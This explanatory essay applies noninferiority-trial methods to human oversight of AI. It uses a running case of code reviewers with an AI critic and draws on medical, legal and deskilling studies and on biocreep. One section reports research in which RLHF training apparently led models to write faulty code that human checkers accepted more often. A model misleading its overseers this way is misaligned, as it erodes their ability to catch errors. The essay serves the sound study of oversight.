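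Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the safety of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each person judged only one question, so the results don't depend on many judgements from a few people. Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, after people saw a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after they heard from a single adviser.

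Some of the rise in accuracy after debate may be due to chance. Each question had two possible answers and about half of the participants started with the wrong general belief, so initial accuracy should have been near 50%. The debate group started below that, and its accuracy would have moved back towards 50% if people had merely guessed again. The percentages correspond to 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group. Their final accuracies differ by 8.9 points, with an interval from about −6 to 24, so these figures alone are not enough to conclude that debate is better than one adviser.

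Neither experiment had a group that reconsidered the question without AI. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study lasted about 11 minutes on average, and some people might have corrected themselves in that time just by thinking. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate this from the effect of the debate, so it cannot provide the loss, C − T, that a noninferiority test needs. Jain and colleagues included an unassisted group, and their simple version of debate scored 2.4 points below it. People who saw the two opposing outputs did no better than unassisted people when the AI's main verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong, so they may have largely ignored both outputs.

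### Code review

The evidence closest to the running case is thin. In 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. According to Jain and colleagues, the critic outperformed individual people, and people working with it did not outperform the critic alone. Comparing assisted people with the critic alone matters to a company deciding whether it still needs human reviewers, but a noninferiority test would compare assisted people with unassisted ones.

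*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Developers tried one tool that presented an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

Reviewers may ignore a tool they dislike, so their preferences are useful to know, but they are a poor substitute for a catch rate. In the radiology experiment described next, only 13% of those surveyed thought the AI was unlikely to be helpful in practice, even though it did not improve their average performance. The experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* did include an unassisted group, but with 29 developers it was far too small to rule out a 5-point loss.

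### Radiologists who see AI predictions

Experiments in medicine and law have tested professionals on tasks much like their usual work. The professionals judge patients or defendants, and the AI only gives advice. In the running case, an AI system also produces the work under review, so the critic and the coding agent may share blind spots. Reading an X-ray carries no directly comparable risk, so the experiments are more informative about how experts combine their own judgement with a machine's than about shared blind spots.

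In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimate the probability of various abnormalities. They varied at random whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the answer key, which counted each abnormality as present (1) or absent (0). The main outcome was the average distance between the radiologist's estimate and the key.

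Without AI predictions or clinical history, the average distance was 0.226. With AI predictions, it was 0.003 higher, with a standard error of 0.004, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.005 to 0.011. Agarwal and colleagues set no noninferiority margin, but the interval rules out a worsening of more than about 5% from the original distance.

In the same study, seeing the patient's clinical history reduced the distance by 0.009. The interval for the AI predictions therefore does not rule out a loss as large as the whole benefit of the history. A hospital that would not want radiologists to work without that history could not conclude from this evidence that the AI is harmless.

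The result also varies with the answer key. Agarwal and colleagues tried several alternatives and describe their findings as qualitatively robust, but the estimated effect of the AI changes sign:

- When the key was the specialists' average probability, without rounding it to present or absent, the AI reduced the distance by 0.006 (standard error 0.003).
- When the key came from other participants who had seen only the X-ray, the AI increased the distance by 0.019 (standard error 0.004), or about 9% of the unassisted figure.

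An answer key taken from unassisted colleagues probably makes AI assistance look worse than it is, because radiologists who see the AI's prediction shift their judgments towards it and so away from those of colleagues who did not see it. The same could happen in a code review study that used unassisted reviewers' verdicts as its key.

The average effect again combines benefit in some cases with harm in others, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and they moved towards its predictions. The predictions helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent. They did harm when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and also when the radiologist, working alone, was already confident that nothing was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues divided the cases by the AI's confidence, which is only a rough guide to whether its advice was right.

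Their explanation is that radiologists make two mistakes. They give the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treat it as independent evidence even though it is based on the same X-ray they are reading. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%. Treated as independent evidence, the AI's prediction would triple the odds, raising the chance to 75%. This is correct if the AI detected something the radiologist missed. If the prediction is based only on the same shadow, the radiologist has counted the shadow twice, and the chance is still 50%.

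In Agarwal and colleagues' model, giving the AI too little weight only wastes some of its benefit, whereas double counting can make decisions worse. Code reviewers could easily double count too. If a reviewer is suspicious of an unusual but correct piece of code and the critic also flags it, the critic's comment adds less evidence than it appears to.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a case should usually go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Assistance made the radiologists about 4% slower, so it saved no time that could compensate for a possible loss of accuracy.

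### A judge who sees a risk score

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature or require cash bail. A formula uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk of a missed court date or a new offence, and recommends one of the two options. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of 1,891 cases. The data are interim and cover about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial.

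The error is visible when the judge releases someone who then commits a new offence, but when the judge requires bail, nobody knows what the person would have done if released on a signature. This is called the selective labels problem. It also affects code review, where a team may never learn whether a rejected change would have caused harm.

Random assignment partly solves the problem. The share of people who would offend if released should be the same in both groups, so it cancels out of the comparison. What remains is:

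change in error rate = 2 × change in the share released who then offend + change in the share given cash bail

Here the error rate gives equal weight to an unnecessary bail requirement and a release followed by an offence. The 2 appears because the number of potential offenders and the number of people given bail are both held fixed. If the judge releases one more potential offender, one more person who would not have offended must be given bail instead, which adds two errors.

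Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendation did not change the error rate, and described their estimates as relatively precise. They did not set a noninferiority margin. About a quarter of the people in the study committed a new offence. If that rate was similar among those released and those given bail, a rough calculation gives a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points and a confidence interval that extends about 7 points either way. The trial could then rule out a 10-point increase in errors but not a 5-point increase.

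Another reason to expect a small effect is that the recommendation changed few decisions. In their preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report figures equivalent to the judge's decision matching the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge did not see it and 75.5% when the judge did. If seeing the recommendation only ever moved the judge towards it, it changed about 5.6% of decisions, and the error rate could have risen by at most 5.6 points even if every change was a mistake. The 5.6-point difference is uncertain, with an interval from about 2 to 10 points.

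The judge's independence probably prevented some harm, because following the recommendation in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. But the result is weak evidence about how the recommendations would affect a judge who trusted the formula more. The same judge also decided both groups of cases, so the trial cannot measure how much the effect varies between decision-makers.

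An important strength of the trial, for comparison with human oversight of AI, is that the judge handled real cases, at their natural frequency, with real consequences. That realism also brings the selective labels problem. One further effect of this problem is that we can't sort every case by whether the advice was right, because the right answer is unknown whenever the judge required bail.

### The MASAI trial of mammography screening

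The MASAI trial did set a noninferiority margin. It compared AI-supported screening with the Swedish standard, in which two radiologists read every mammogram (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). It randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Lund University explains that the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

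The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. The abstract, reproduced by France's Institut National du Cancer, gives a noninferiority margin of 20%. AI-supported screening would be judged noninferior if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate at least 1.20 times the rate with standard reading.

epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) gives the results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial passed. The word "matches" in the headline goes further than the data, which allow anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase.

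MASAI passed because the observed interval cancer rate was lower with AI, but the result was close. The rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. With 84 in the AI group, the upper limit would have been about 1.21 and the trial would have failed. If AI support made no difference and 93 interval cancers were expected in each group, a trial of this size would have about a 24% chance of passing. Raising that chance to 90% would take roughly seven times as many women.

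With standard reading, radiologists found 73.8% of cancers at screening, and 26.2% appeared later as interval cancers. If the total number of cancers stayed the same, the 20% increase in interval cancers that the margin allows would lower the share caught at screening by about 5 points, to about 69%. That margin is much stricter than one that preserves half of the radiologists' contribution, which would allow a loss of about 37 points. The abstract states the 20% without deriving it from the harm that a missed cancer causes.

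Screening with AI had a higher catch rate, at 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), but the catch rate alone could mislead. The rates imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening with AI support and about 5.0 without it, an increase of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the additional cancers would probably have surfaced after the next screening, or never. Finding them raises the catch rate even if it prevents few interval cancers. An AI critic could similarly help reviewers report many more minor faults without greatly reducing the number of faults that later cause trouble.

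Interval cancers are a better test because they appear whether or not the radiologist or the AI noticed anything. In software, the nearest equivalent would be serious bugs found after approval. Counting them avoids artificial test cases and short sessions, but requires a very large number of changes and a long wait. A company would also have to make sure that both groups' changes were tested equally thoroughly after approval.

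MASAI tested the combined effect of giving radiologists AI marks on the image and often removing the second reader, not the effect of advice alone. The combined effect is also what matters to a company that introduces an AI critic and cuts its reviewing staff at the same time. The overall result does not show what happened to the women whose cancers received a low risk score. An AI mistake could harm these women in two ways, by leaving suspicious areas unmarked and by sending the mammogram to only one radiologist.

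## When the unassisted baseline itself changes

A margin based on M1 relies on the constancy assumption. In the running case, the assumption is that unassisted reviewers still add about as much to the automatic tests as they did when the evaluator measured M1.

The FDA uses ACE inhibitors for heart failure as an example of how the assumption can become doubtful. Trials repeatedly showed that these drugs prevent deaths when added to diuretics and, often, digoxin. Since then, beta blockers and spironolactone have also become standard treatments. The FDA does not know whether ACE inhibitors still have the same effect in patients who also take these newer drugs, so an M1 taken from the old trials could be too large. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* (Julious, 2011) refers to other treatments whose effect over placebo has fallen over time, a pattern it calls placebo creep. If treatment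 has changed a great deal since the old trials, the FDA may consider a noninferiority trial unjustified.

The assumption that overseers' unassisted performance stays constant can fail because the AI system's faults become harder to see, reviewers lose skill, or the mix of cases changes.

### A margin larger than the whole effect

In the earlier example, M1 was 9 percentage points and the margin was half that, 4.5 points. Suppose reviewers really did add 9 points at the time, raising the share of faults caught from 40% to 49%, but now add only 4, for a total of 44%. The old margin is now larger than their whole contribution. A critic that made reviewers miss every fault would cause a loss of 4 points, and it would pass as noninferior in a large enough study.

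That study would need more than 200,000 planted faults per group to have a 90% chance of passing the useless critic. With the 2,570 per group that the evaluator originally planned, the chance is about 5.5%. A critic that destroys half of what reviewers add had a 2.5% chance of passing when reviewers added 9 points, and has a 44% chance now that they add 4. To preserve half of the reviewers' current contribution, the evaluator would need a margin of 2 points and about 12,900 faults per group.

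The measured loss is still valid because both groups review the same faults during the same period. Only the margin is out of date, and comparing the two groups does not show this.

### Faults that are harder to see

When a company replaces its coding agent with a stronger one, the new agent will probably make fewer mistakes, but reviewers may find the remaining ones harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could check a model's work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

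The trained model's faulty programs were less readable, contained fewer of the common errors that the students looked for first, and often passed the simple tests that the students wrote. Another 35 people judged answers to questions about long texts. One version of the training raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%, and another raised it from 46.7% to 70.2%. The training hardly improved the model's accuracy.

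However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the training. It cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model, which scores answers during training, was not given the text, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the two question-answering set-ups and used a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and the model did not learn to exploit the reward model. In the programming task, the training cut short about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

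This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, though Chandna and colleagues still consider that a plausible risk. They did not repeat the tests on people, and their criticism does not affect the finding that students caught far fewer faults in one version's programs than in the other's. The unassisted baseline can therefore drop by 18 points when only the model changes, but it is unclear how often a normal update would have such a large effect. Wen and colleagues also found that a model trained to be correct, rather than to win approval, misled people far less often, so the effect depends on what the model is trained for as well as how capable it is.

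Most later tests used AI systems instead of people as checkers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote answers with 15 that checked them, and reports that checkers rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, which became rarer as the models improved. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested the checking of difficult mathematics. Three leading models of the time all found errors more easily in the work of the weakest of the three than in the work of the other two. An earlier study of code, *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024), found no significant difference between wrong programs from stronger and weaker models, but all of its models were much weaker than today's.

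Length may explain part of the pattern. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), an AI system caught fewer errors in longer medical answers. Differences in length accounted for roughly 35% to 43% of the gap between the models that wrote the answers. If the same is true of code review, a company could protect its baseline somewhat by limiting the size of each change.

People may not respond to stronger models as AI checkers do. For example, a person might find a fault more easily in clean, well-organised code. But *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and number of citations, and that fluent writing could hide factual errors. So it is reasonable to expect unassisted reviewers to catch a smaller share of a stronger model's faults, though any estimate of the drop is a guess until someone measures it.

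### Reviewers who lose skill

Reviewers who rely on a critic for months may get worse at finding faults without it. Suppose they caught 80% of faults before they started using the critic. A year later, they catch 74% alone and 76% with the critic. A new study would show that the critic improves the catch rate by 2 points, even though the assisted rate is now 4 points below the original unassisted rate.

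Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found signs that doctors became worse at unassisted colonoscopy after AI was introduced. Four Polish centres adopted an AI tool that points out polyps during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The date of each examination determined whether it used AI, so the doctors still did some without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate among the 648 patients examined without AI was 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

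This is a large drop. For comparison, Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points while doctors were using it. If a centre used AI for only some of its patients, lower detection in the others could offset much of that gain.

But the study was observational and compared two periods, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, other changes in the patients and the season as possible explanations.

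There was also no independent record of which patients had adenomas, so a lower detection rate could mean that doctors missed more adenomas or that fewer patients had them. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. This is only mildly reassuring, because the interval is consistent with a rise or fall of about half.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no significant loss in unassisted detection in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it and after they stopped. They found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of patients in the first phase and 30.0% in the last. After adjusting for which doctors did the examinations, the odds ratio was 0.95, with an interval from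 0.82 to 1.11. This range corresponds to anything from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 2. The result would pass a 5-point margin, though nobody set one in advance.

For the six experienced doctors, who best match the Polish ones, the same calculation allows a loss of about 5 points. The Polish interval starts at 1.6, so the two studies are compatible with a moderate loss among experts. Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, an evaluator who takes the critic away from regular users for a short study would measure their unassisted performance at its worst and overestimate the critic's benefit.

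Randomised experiments can rule out trends over time, but most are short and test beginners or members of the public. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available, and the other worked alone. Both groups then did three more problems without AI. The group that had used AI solved 57% of these, and the other group solved 74%.

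Part of that gap may have come from how Liu and colleagues excluded people who could not do fractions, because AI could hide this inability in one group but not in the other. They fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%), with an interval of roughly 1 to 11 points. People who said they had asked the AI mainly for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%. People chose for themselves whether to ask for answers or hints, so this difference may partly reflect differences between the people who made each choice.

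About 15 minutes is too short a time to destroy an established skill. The people who had used AI may have become less willing to try, since they also skipped more problems. This difference was not significant in the second experiment, however. If human overseers made less effort, their unassisted catch rate would fall just as it would if they lost skill, but the decline might be easier to reverse.

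Other randomised trials disagree about the direction of the effect. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin found that professional software engineers who used AI while learning a new programming library scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In a supervised experiment with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, and most of it remained a week later.

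Two studies come closer to the task of finding faults. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake and discussed them with an AI system over a month. Their unassisted accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. But Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that no group did the same task for a month without AI, so the fall may have had other causes, such as boredom or harder items.

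Trattner also reports an experiment in which 552 US adults practised checking health claims. One group saw the AI's verdict first, another saw the evidence first, and a third practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without AI. The two AI groups did not differ significantly, but the data could not establish equivalence to within 5 points either. Trattner warns that a drop in performance when people lose access to AI does not by itself prove they have lost skill, because it may reflect only what the AI was contributing. To detect a loss of skill, an evaluator has to compare former users with similar people who practised without AI, and test both groups some time later.

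None of these studies shows that experienced code reviewers lose skill when they use a critic. The Polish result is the most relevant because it concerns experts doing their normal work, but it is also one of the easiest to explain in other ways. Still, it gives evaluators good reason not to assume that the unassisted group performs as well as it did before reviewers began using the critic.

### A different mix of cases

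M1 is an average over different kinds of faults, so it can change even if reviewers catch each kind as often as before. Suppose reviewers add 16 points for simple slips, such as using the wrong variable, but only 2 for misunderstood requirements. If faults are split evenly between the two kinds, M1 is 9 points. If a new coding agent makes fewer slips, so that only one fault in seven is a slip, M1 drops to 4.

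This is the easiest of the three failures to correct. The FDA advises adjusting the estimate of a drug's effect when the mix of patients has changed and the effect in each kind of patient is known. An evaluator can similarly recalculate M1 for the new mix of fault types if the original study reported results for each type. The adjustment does not help if slips have also become harder to see, or if the new agent makes a kind of mistake the original study did not include.

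Better automatic tests also change the mix of faults that reach reviewers. Suppose that tests improve from catching 40% of faults to catching 45%, and that the extra 5 points are all faults that reviewers used to catch. In the unassisted group, tests and reviewers together still catch 49%, but the reviewers' contribution has fallen from 9 points to 4. An evaluator who checks only the group's overall catch rate would miss that fall.

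New tests probably catch mainly the obvious faults, which reviewers are also good at finding. In the example, the share of the remaining faults that reviewers catch falls from 15% to about 7%, so a relative margin, like the one the FDA used for later clot-dissolving drugs, would be out of date too. A relative margin would help if the new tests caught a random selection of faults, because reviewers would then still catch 15% of what the tests missed, or about 8 points.

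A change in the mix of reviewers can also shift the baseline. In the Norwegian study, the less experienced doctors as a group found polyps in 31.9% of patients before using AI and 36.3% after giving it up, but those with low detection rates did few examinations in the last phase. If each doctor had kept the same detection rate as in the first phase, the group's average would still have risen to 35.8%. A company whose weaker reviewers leave, or whose best ones move to other work, could likewise mistake a change in staff for a change in skill.

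### How long a baseline stays valid

A coding agent can change several times a year, whereas a drug stays chemically the same for decades, even if the patients and their other treatments change. The table shows what happens to a fixed margin of 4.5 points if each new model reduces the reviewers' contribution by a fifth.

| Model changes since the measurement | Reviewers' contribution (points) | Share of it that a 4.5-point margin lets them lose |
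|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 7.2 | 63% |
| 2 | 5.8 | 78% |
| 3 | 4.6 | 98% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 122% |

With a new model every three months, the margin would exceed the contribution after a year. If each model reduced the contribution by a tenth, this would take seven new models, or 21 months. Both rates are invented, and none of the studies above followed the same reviewers over a series of models. Some updates may make no difference, but a single round of training produced the 18-point drop that Wen and colleagues measured.

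A baseline becomes doubtful when the company changes the coding agent or the automatic tests, or when reviewers have used a critic regularly for some time, so a fixed expiry date would make little sense. In Poland, the fall in detection appeared within about three months. At the present pace of model releases, an evaluator should probably recheck a baseline measured on an earlier model before trusting it.

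Another option, from the European Medicines Agency, is to choose a stricter margin from the start if the sponsor expects the constancy assumption to fail. An evaluator who wanted the baseline in the table to stay usable through two model changes would set the margin at half of 5.8 points, or 2.9 points, instead of half of 9. The study would then need about 6,200 planted faults per group instead of 2,570. The evaluator would also have to guess the rate of decline correctly, so measuring the reviewers' contribution again will often take less work and be safer.

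## How a chain of comparisons lowers the standard

The standard can fall when a company tests each new arrangement against the last one that passed, even if the reviewers, the faults and the automatic tests stay the same. Suppose unassisted reviewers catch 80% of faults and reviewers with an AI critic catch 77%. The critic passes at a margin of 5 points and becomes part of normal review. A second critic, tested against the first, lowers the catch rate to 74%, and a third, tested against the second, lowers it to 71%. Each study correctly found a loss of less than 5 points, but the catch rate is now 9 points lower than it was without AI.

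This lowering of the standard through successive comparisons is called biocreep. The term was already in use when D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003), in *Non-inferiority trials*, discussed "the fear of what is called 'biocreep'" as one of the problems in choosing a margin. Fleming (2007), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, blamed lenient margins, which he thought could let ineffective drugs onto the market after two or three generations of trials.

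### How much a chain can lose

If each of k comparisons uses a margin of M points, the chain allows a loss of up to k × M points. If each comparison preserves a fraction q of its comparator's effect, the chain guarantees only q^k of the first comparator's effect. The table shows the worst case for three kinds of margin. The 20% in the last column is the margin from the Swedish mammography trial.

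| Comparisons in the chain | Catch rate, starting at 80%, with a 5-point margin | Share of the original effect kept, if each step keeps half | Missed cases relative to the start, with a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 1.20 times |
| 2 | 70% | 25% | 1.44 times |
| 3 | 65% | 12.5% | 1.73 times |
| 5 | 55% | 3.1% | 2.49 times |

If each comparison must preserve half of the remaining effect, the effect never disappears entirely in theory, but the margin must halve each time. In the earlier example, human review added 9 points to the automatic tests, so the margins for three successive comparisons would be 4.5, 2.25 and about 1.1 points. The number of planted faults needed per group would rise from about 2,570 to more than 10,000 and then to more than 41,000. An evaluator who kept the margin at 4.5 points to save work would allow the reviewers' whole contribution to disappear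 in two comparisons.

The worst case is very unlikely if the studies are sound. A critic whose true loss equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing, so three such critics would all pass less than 2 times in 100,000. Smaller losses are a more realistic danger. A critic that is 2 points worse than its comparator passes about 48% of the time in a study with 1,345 planted faults per group and a 5-point margin. A company that tried ten critics in turn, each 2 points worse than the one in use, could expect to accept four or five of them and lose 8 to 10 points.

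Careless studies make large losses much more likely. Mo and colleagues simulated a chain of four treatments, each 10 points less effective than the one before. When every patient took the assigned treatment, the first had only a 2% chance of being accepted. When 30% of each group took the other group's treatment, the fourth had a 7% chance of becoming the new standard, although it was 40 points less effective than the original. That much switching makes a true loss of 10 points look like a loss of 4, so each comparison had about a 50% chance of accepting the worse treatment.

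Oversight does not have to get worse along a chain of comparisons, because some new arrangements are better than the ones they replace. Whether it does depends on how good the candidate arrangements are and how well the studies filter out the bad ones.

### Lenient margins and weak first evidence

Fleming shows that a lenient margin can let inferior drugs pass. In an antibiotic trial with 300 patients, an 80% cure rate on the standard drug and a margin of 15 points, the new drug passes even if its observed cure rate is 5.9 points lower. A drug that is truly 10 points worse, leaving 30% of patients uncured instead of 20%, passes 18% of the time. A 10-point margin would reduce that to 2.5%, but the trial would need 672 patients. Some drug companies argued for keeping the wider margin.

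His main example is a series of antifungal drugs for patients who have a fever and dangerously few white blood cells. The original drug, amphotericin B, won approval in the 1970s based on trials with fewer than 100 patients, which gave no reliable evidence of benefit. A newer form, liposomal amphotericin B, then matched it in a noninferiority trial, where both had a 49% success rate. The next candidate, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the liposomal form. The confidence interval for that loss ran from 0.1 to 12 percentage points.

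Voriconazole was therefore significantly worse, but it would have passed with a 15-point margin. An FDA advisory committee concluded in 2001 that the data were inadequate. If the agency had approved voriconazole for this use anyway, a fourth drug tested against it with the same margin could have had a success rate as low as 9%.

The success rate of the liposomal drug also fell from 49% in one trial to 30% in the next, largely because the trials defined persistent fever differently. The decline from drug to drug would have been hard to separate from the effect of this change in definition.

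This series had a problem before any creep began, because nobody had properly shown that the original drug worked. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* addresses the same problem for non-drug treatments, advising that researchers usually do better to run a superiority trial when no well-established standard exists. Such a trial could establish the new treatment as the standard.

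### Eleven simulated trials in a row

To find out how often a chain ends in a useless drug, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated whole series of trials. They measured a drug's effect by how many times faster patients on placebo suffered the outcome, such as death, than patients on the drug. A higher number is therefore better, and 1 means no effect. Each series ran as follows:

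1. A first trial compares a drug with placebo. The drug's true effect is 1.5.
2. A second trial compares a new drug, drawn at random from a population of candidates, with the first. The new drug passes if the synthesis method shows that it keeps at least half of the comparator's effect.
3. The approved drug with the highest estimated effect becomes the comparator for the next trial.
4. The series continues until there have been ten noninferiority trials.

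Everson-Stewart and Emerson ran 1,000 repetitions for each combination of assumptions. They called a drug ineffective if its true effect was 1.10 or less and harmful if it was below 1. They then counted the repetitions in which at least one such drug won approval.

When each drug's effect stayed constant, biocreep was rare. In one typical setting, the average candidate had an effect of 1.36, somewhat worse than the first drug, and each trial ended after 100 outcome events. Ineffective drugs were approved in 0.6% of repetitions. The comparator's median true effect was still 1.5 after the last trial, with 90% of repetitions between 1.29 and 1.70. The standard rose and fell from trial to trial but did not steadily decline.

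The worst results with constant effects came from a population of poor candidates, whose average effect was 1.17. The table shows this population's results when the effects were constant and when they were not.

| Effect of each drug over the series | Ineffective drug approved, 100 events per trial | Ineffective drug approved, 500 events per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Varies at random between trials | 13.3% | 3.5% |
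| Shrinks steadily | 16.3% | 10.2% |

The constancy assumption fails in the last two rows. Everson-Stewart and Emerson assumed that the drugs work only in some patients. In the second row, the share of patients who respond varied at random, mostly between 56% and 93%. In the third row, it fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last, as might happen if patients who already have a drug that works for them stop volunteering for research.

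As responsive patients become rarer, good and bad drugs perform more alike, so a useless drug seems only slightly worse than the comparator. The analysis still assumes the comparator has the effect it had when nearly all patients responded. Larger trials reduce chance error, so they cut the failure rate from 6.0% to 1.0% when effects were constant. They helped much less when effects shrank, because they can't correct an outdated estimate of the comparator's effect.

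The results were far worse when the analysis treated the comparator's estimated effect as exact. With a steadily shrinking effect, ineffective drugs were then approved in up to 48% of repetitions and harmful ones in up to 36%. This analysis ignores uncertainty that grows with every comparison, because the estimate for each new drug includes the errors of all earlier trials. With 100 events per trial, the standard error of one comparison is about 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. After the placebo trial and three further comparisons, it is about 0.4, as large as the first drug's whole effect (the logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405).

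Creep also depends on where the candidates come from. In the simulations above, the population of candidates stayed the same however far the standard fell. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also tried a version in which new drugs resembled the current standard but were on average 0.10 worse on the logarithmic scale. Four average steps of that size eliminate the first drug's effect. This version produced ineffective approvals in 23% of repetitions with the correct analysis and in 44% when the analysis ignored the comparator's uncertainty, whereas a fixed population of candidates with little variation had produced none. A company that develops each product by modifying the last one is closer to this version than to the fixed population.

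### An overestimated first effect

Only the first trial in such a chain includes a placebo group, so every later estimate of an effect over placebo depends on its result. If the first estimate is too high, all the later ones contain the same error, and no later trial can reveal it.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson looked for this pattern in the setting with somewhat worse candidates and a shrinking effect. Of the 1,000 repetitions, 19 approved an ineffective drug, and 2 of those approved a harmful one. The first drug's true effect was 0.405 on the logarithmic scale. Its average estimate was 0.553 in the repetitions that approved no ineffective drug, 0.658 in the 19 that approved one, and 0.772 in the 2 that approved a harmful one. The next table shows how much of the true effect a drug could lose in one step if the rule allowed it to lose half of the estimated effect. The table leaves out the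 allowance for chance, which makes the actual test stricter.

| Estimated effect of the first drug | Allowed loss (half the estimate) | Share of the true effect that may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.405 (correct) | 0.203 | 50% |
| 0.553 | 0.277 | 68% |
| 0.658 | 0.329 | 81% |
| 0.772 | 0.386 | 95% |

The estimate was too high on average even in the repetitions without an ineffective drug. Selection is a likely reason. With only 100 events, a drug with this true effect has about an even chance of a significant result, and the trials that reach significance tend to be those that overestimate the effect by chance. A rough calculation gives an average of about 0.55 for the significant trials, which matches the simulation. A chain that starts from a small successful trial will therefore usually start from an overestimate.

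The first ineffective drug typically won approval in the ninth trial of the series, and never before the fifth. Repetitions with an ineffective drug ended with more drugs on the market, an average of 6.9 compared with 3.6 in the others. Several successful comparisons therefore don't ensure that the next one is safe.

### Drugs that work but are much worse than the best

Everson-Stewart and Emerson concluded that biocreep is rare as long as effects are constant, the analysis is appropriate and the margin is reasonable. Odem-Davis and Fleming (2015), in *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials*, found that the risk may be great even when effects are constant. Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted a drug as a failure if it had almost no effect, while Odem-Davis and Fleming counted it as a failure if it kept too little of the standard treatment's effect.

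Their example is pneumonia, where using an antibiotic that is better than nothing but much worse than the best one available would lead to avoidable deaths. The stricter definition also suits human oversight, because a company wants its reviewers to do more than barely improve on the automatic tests.

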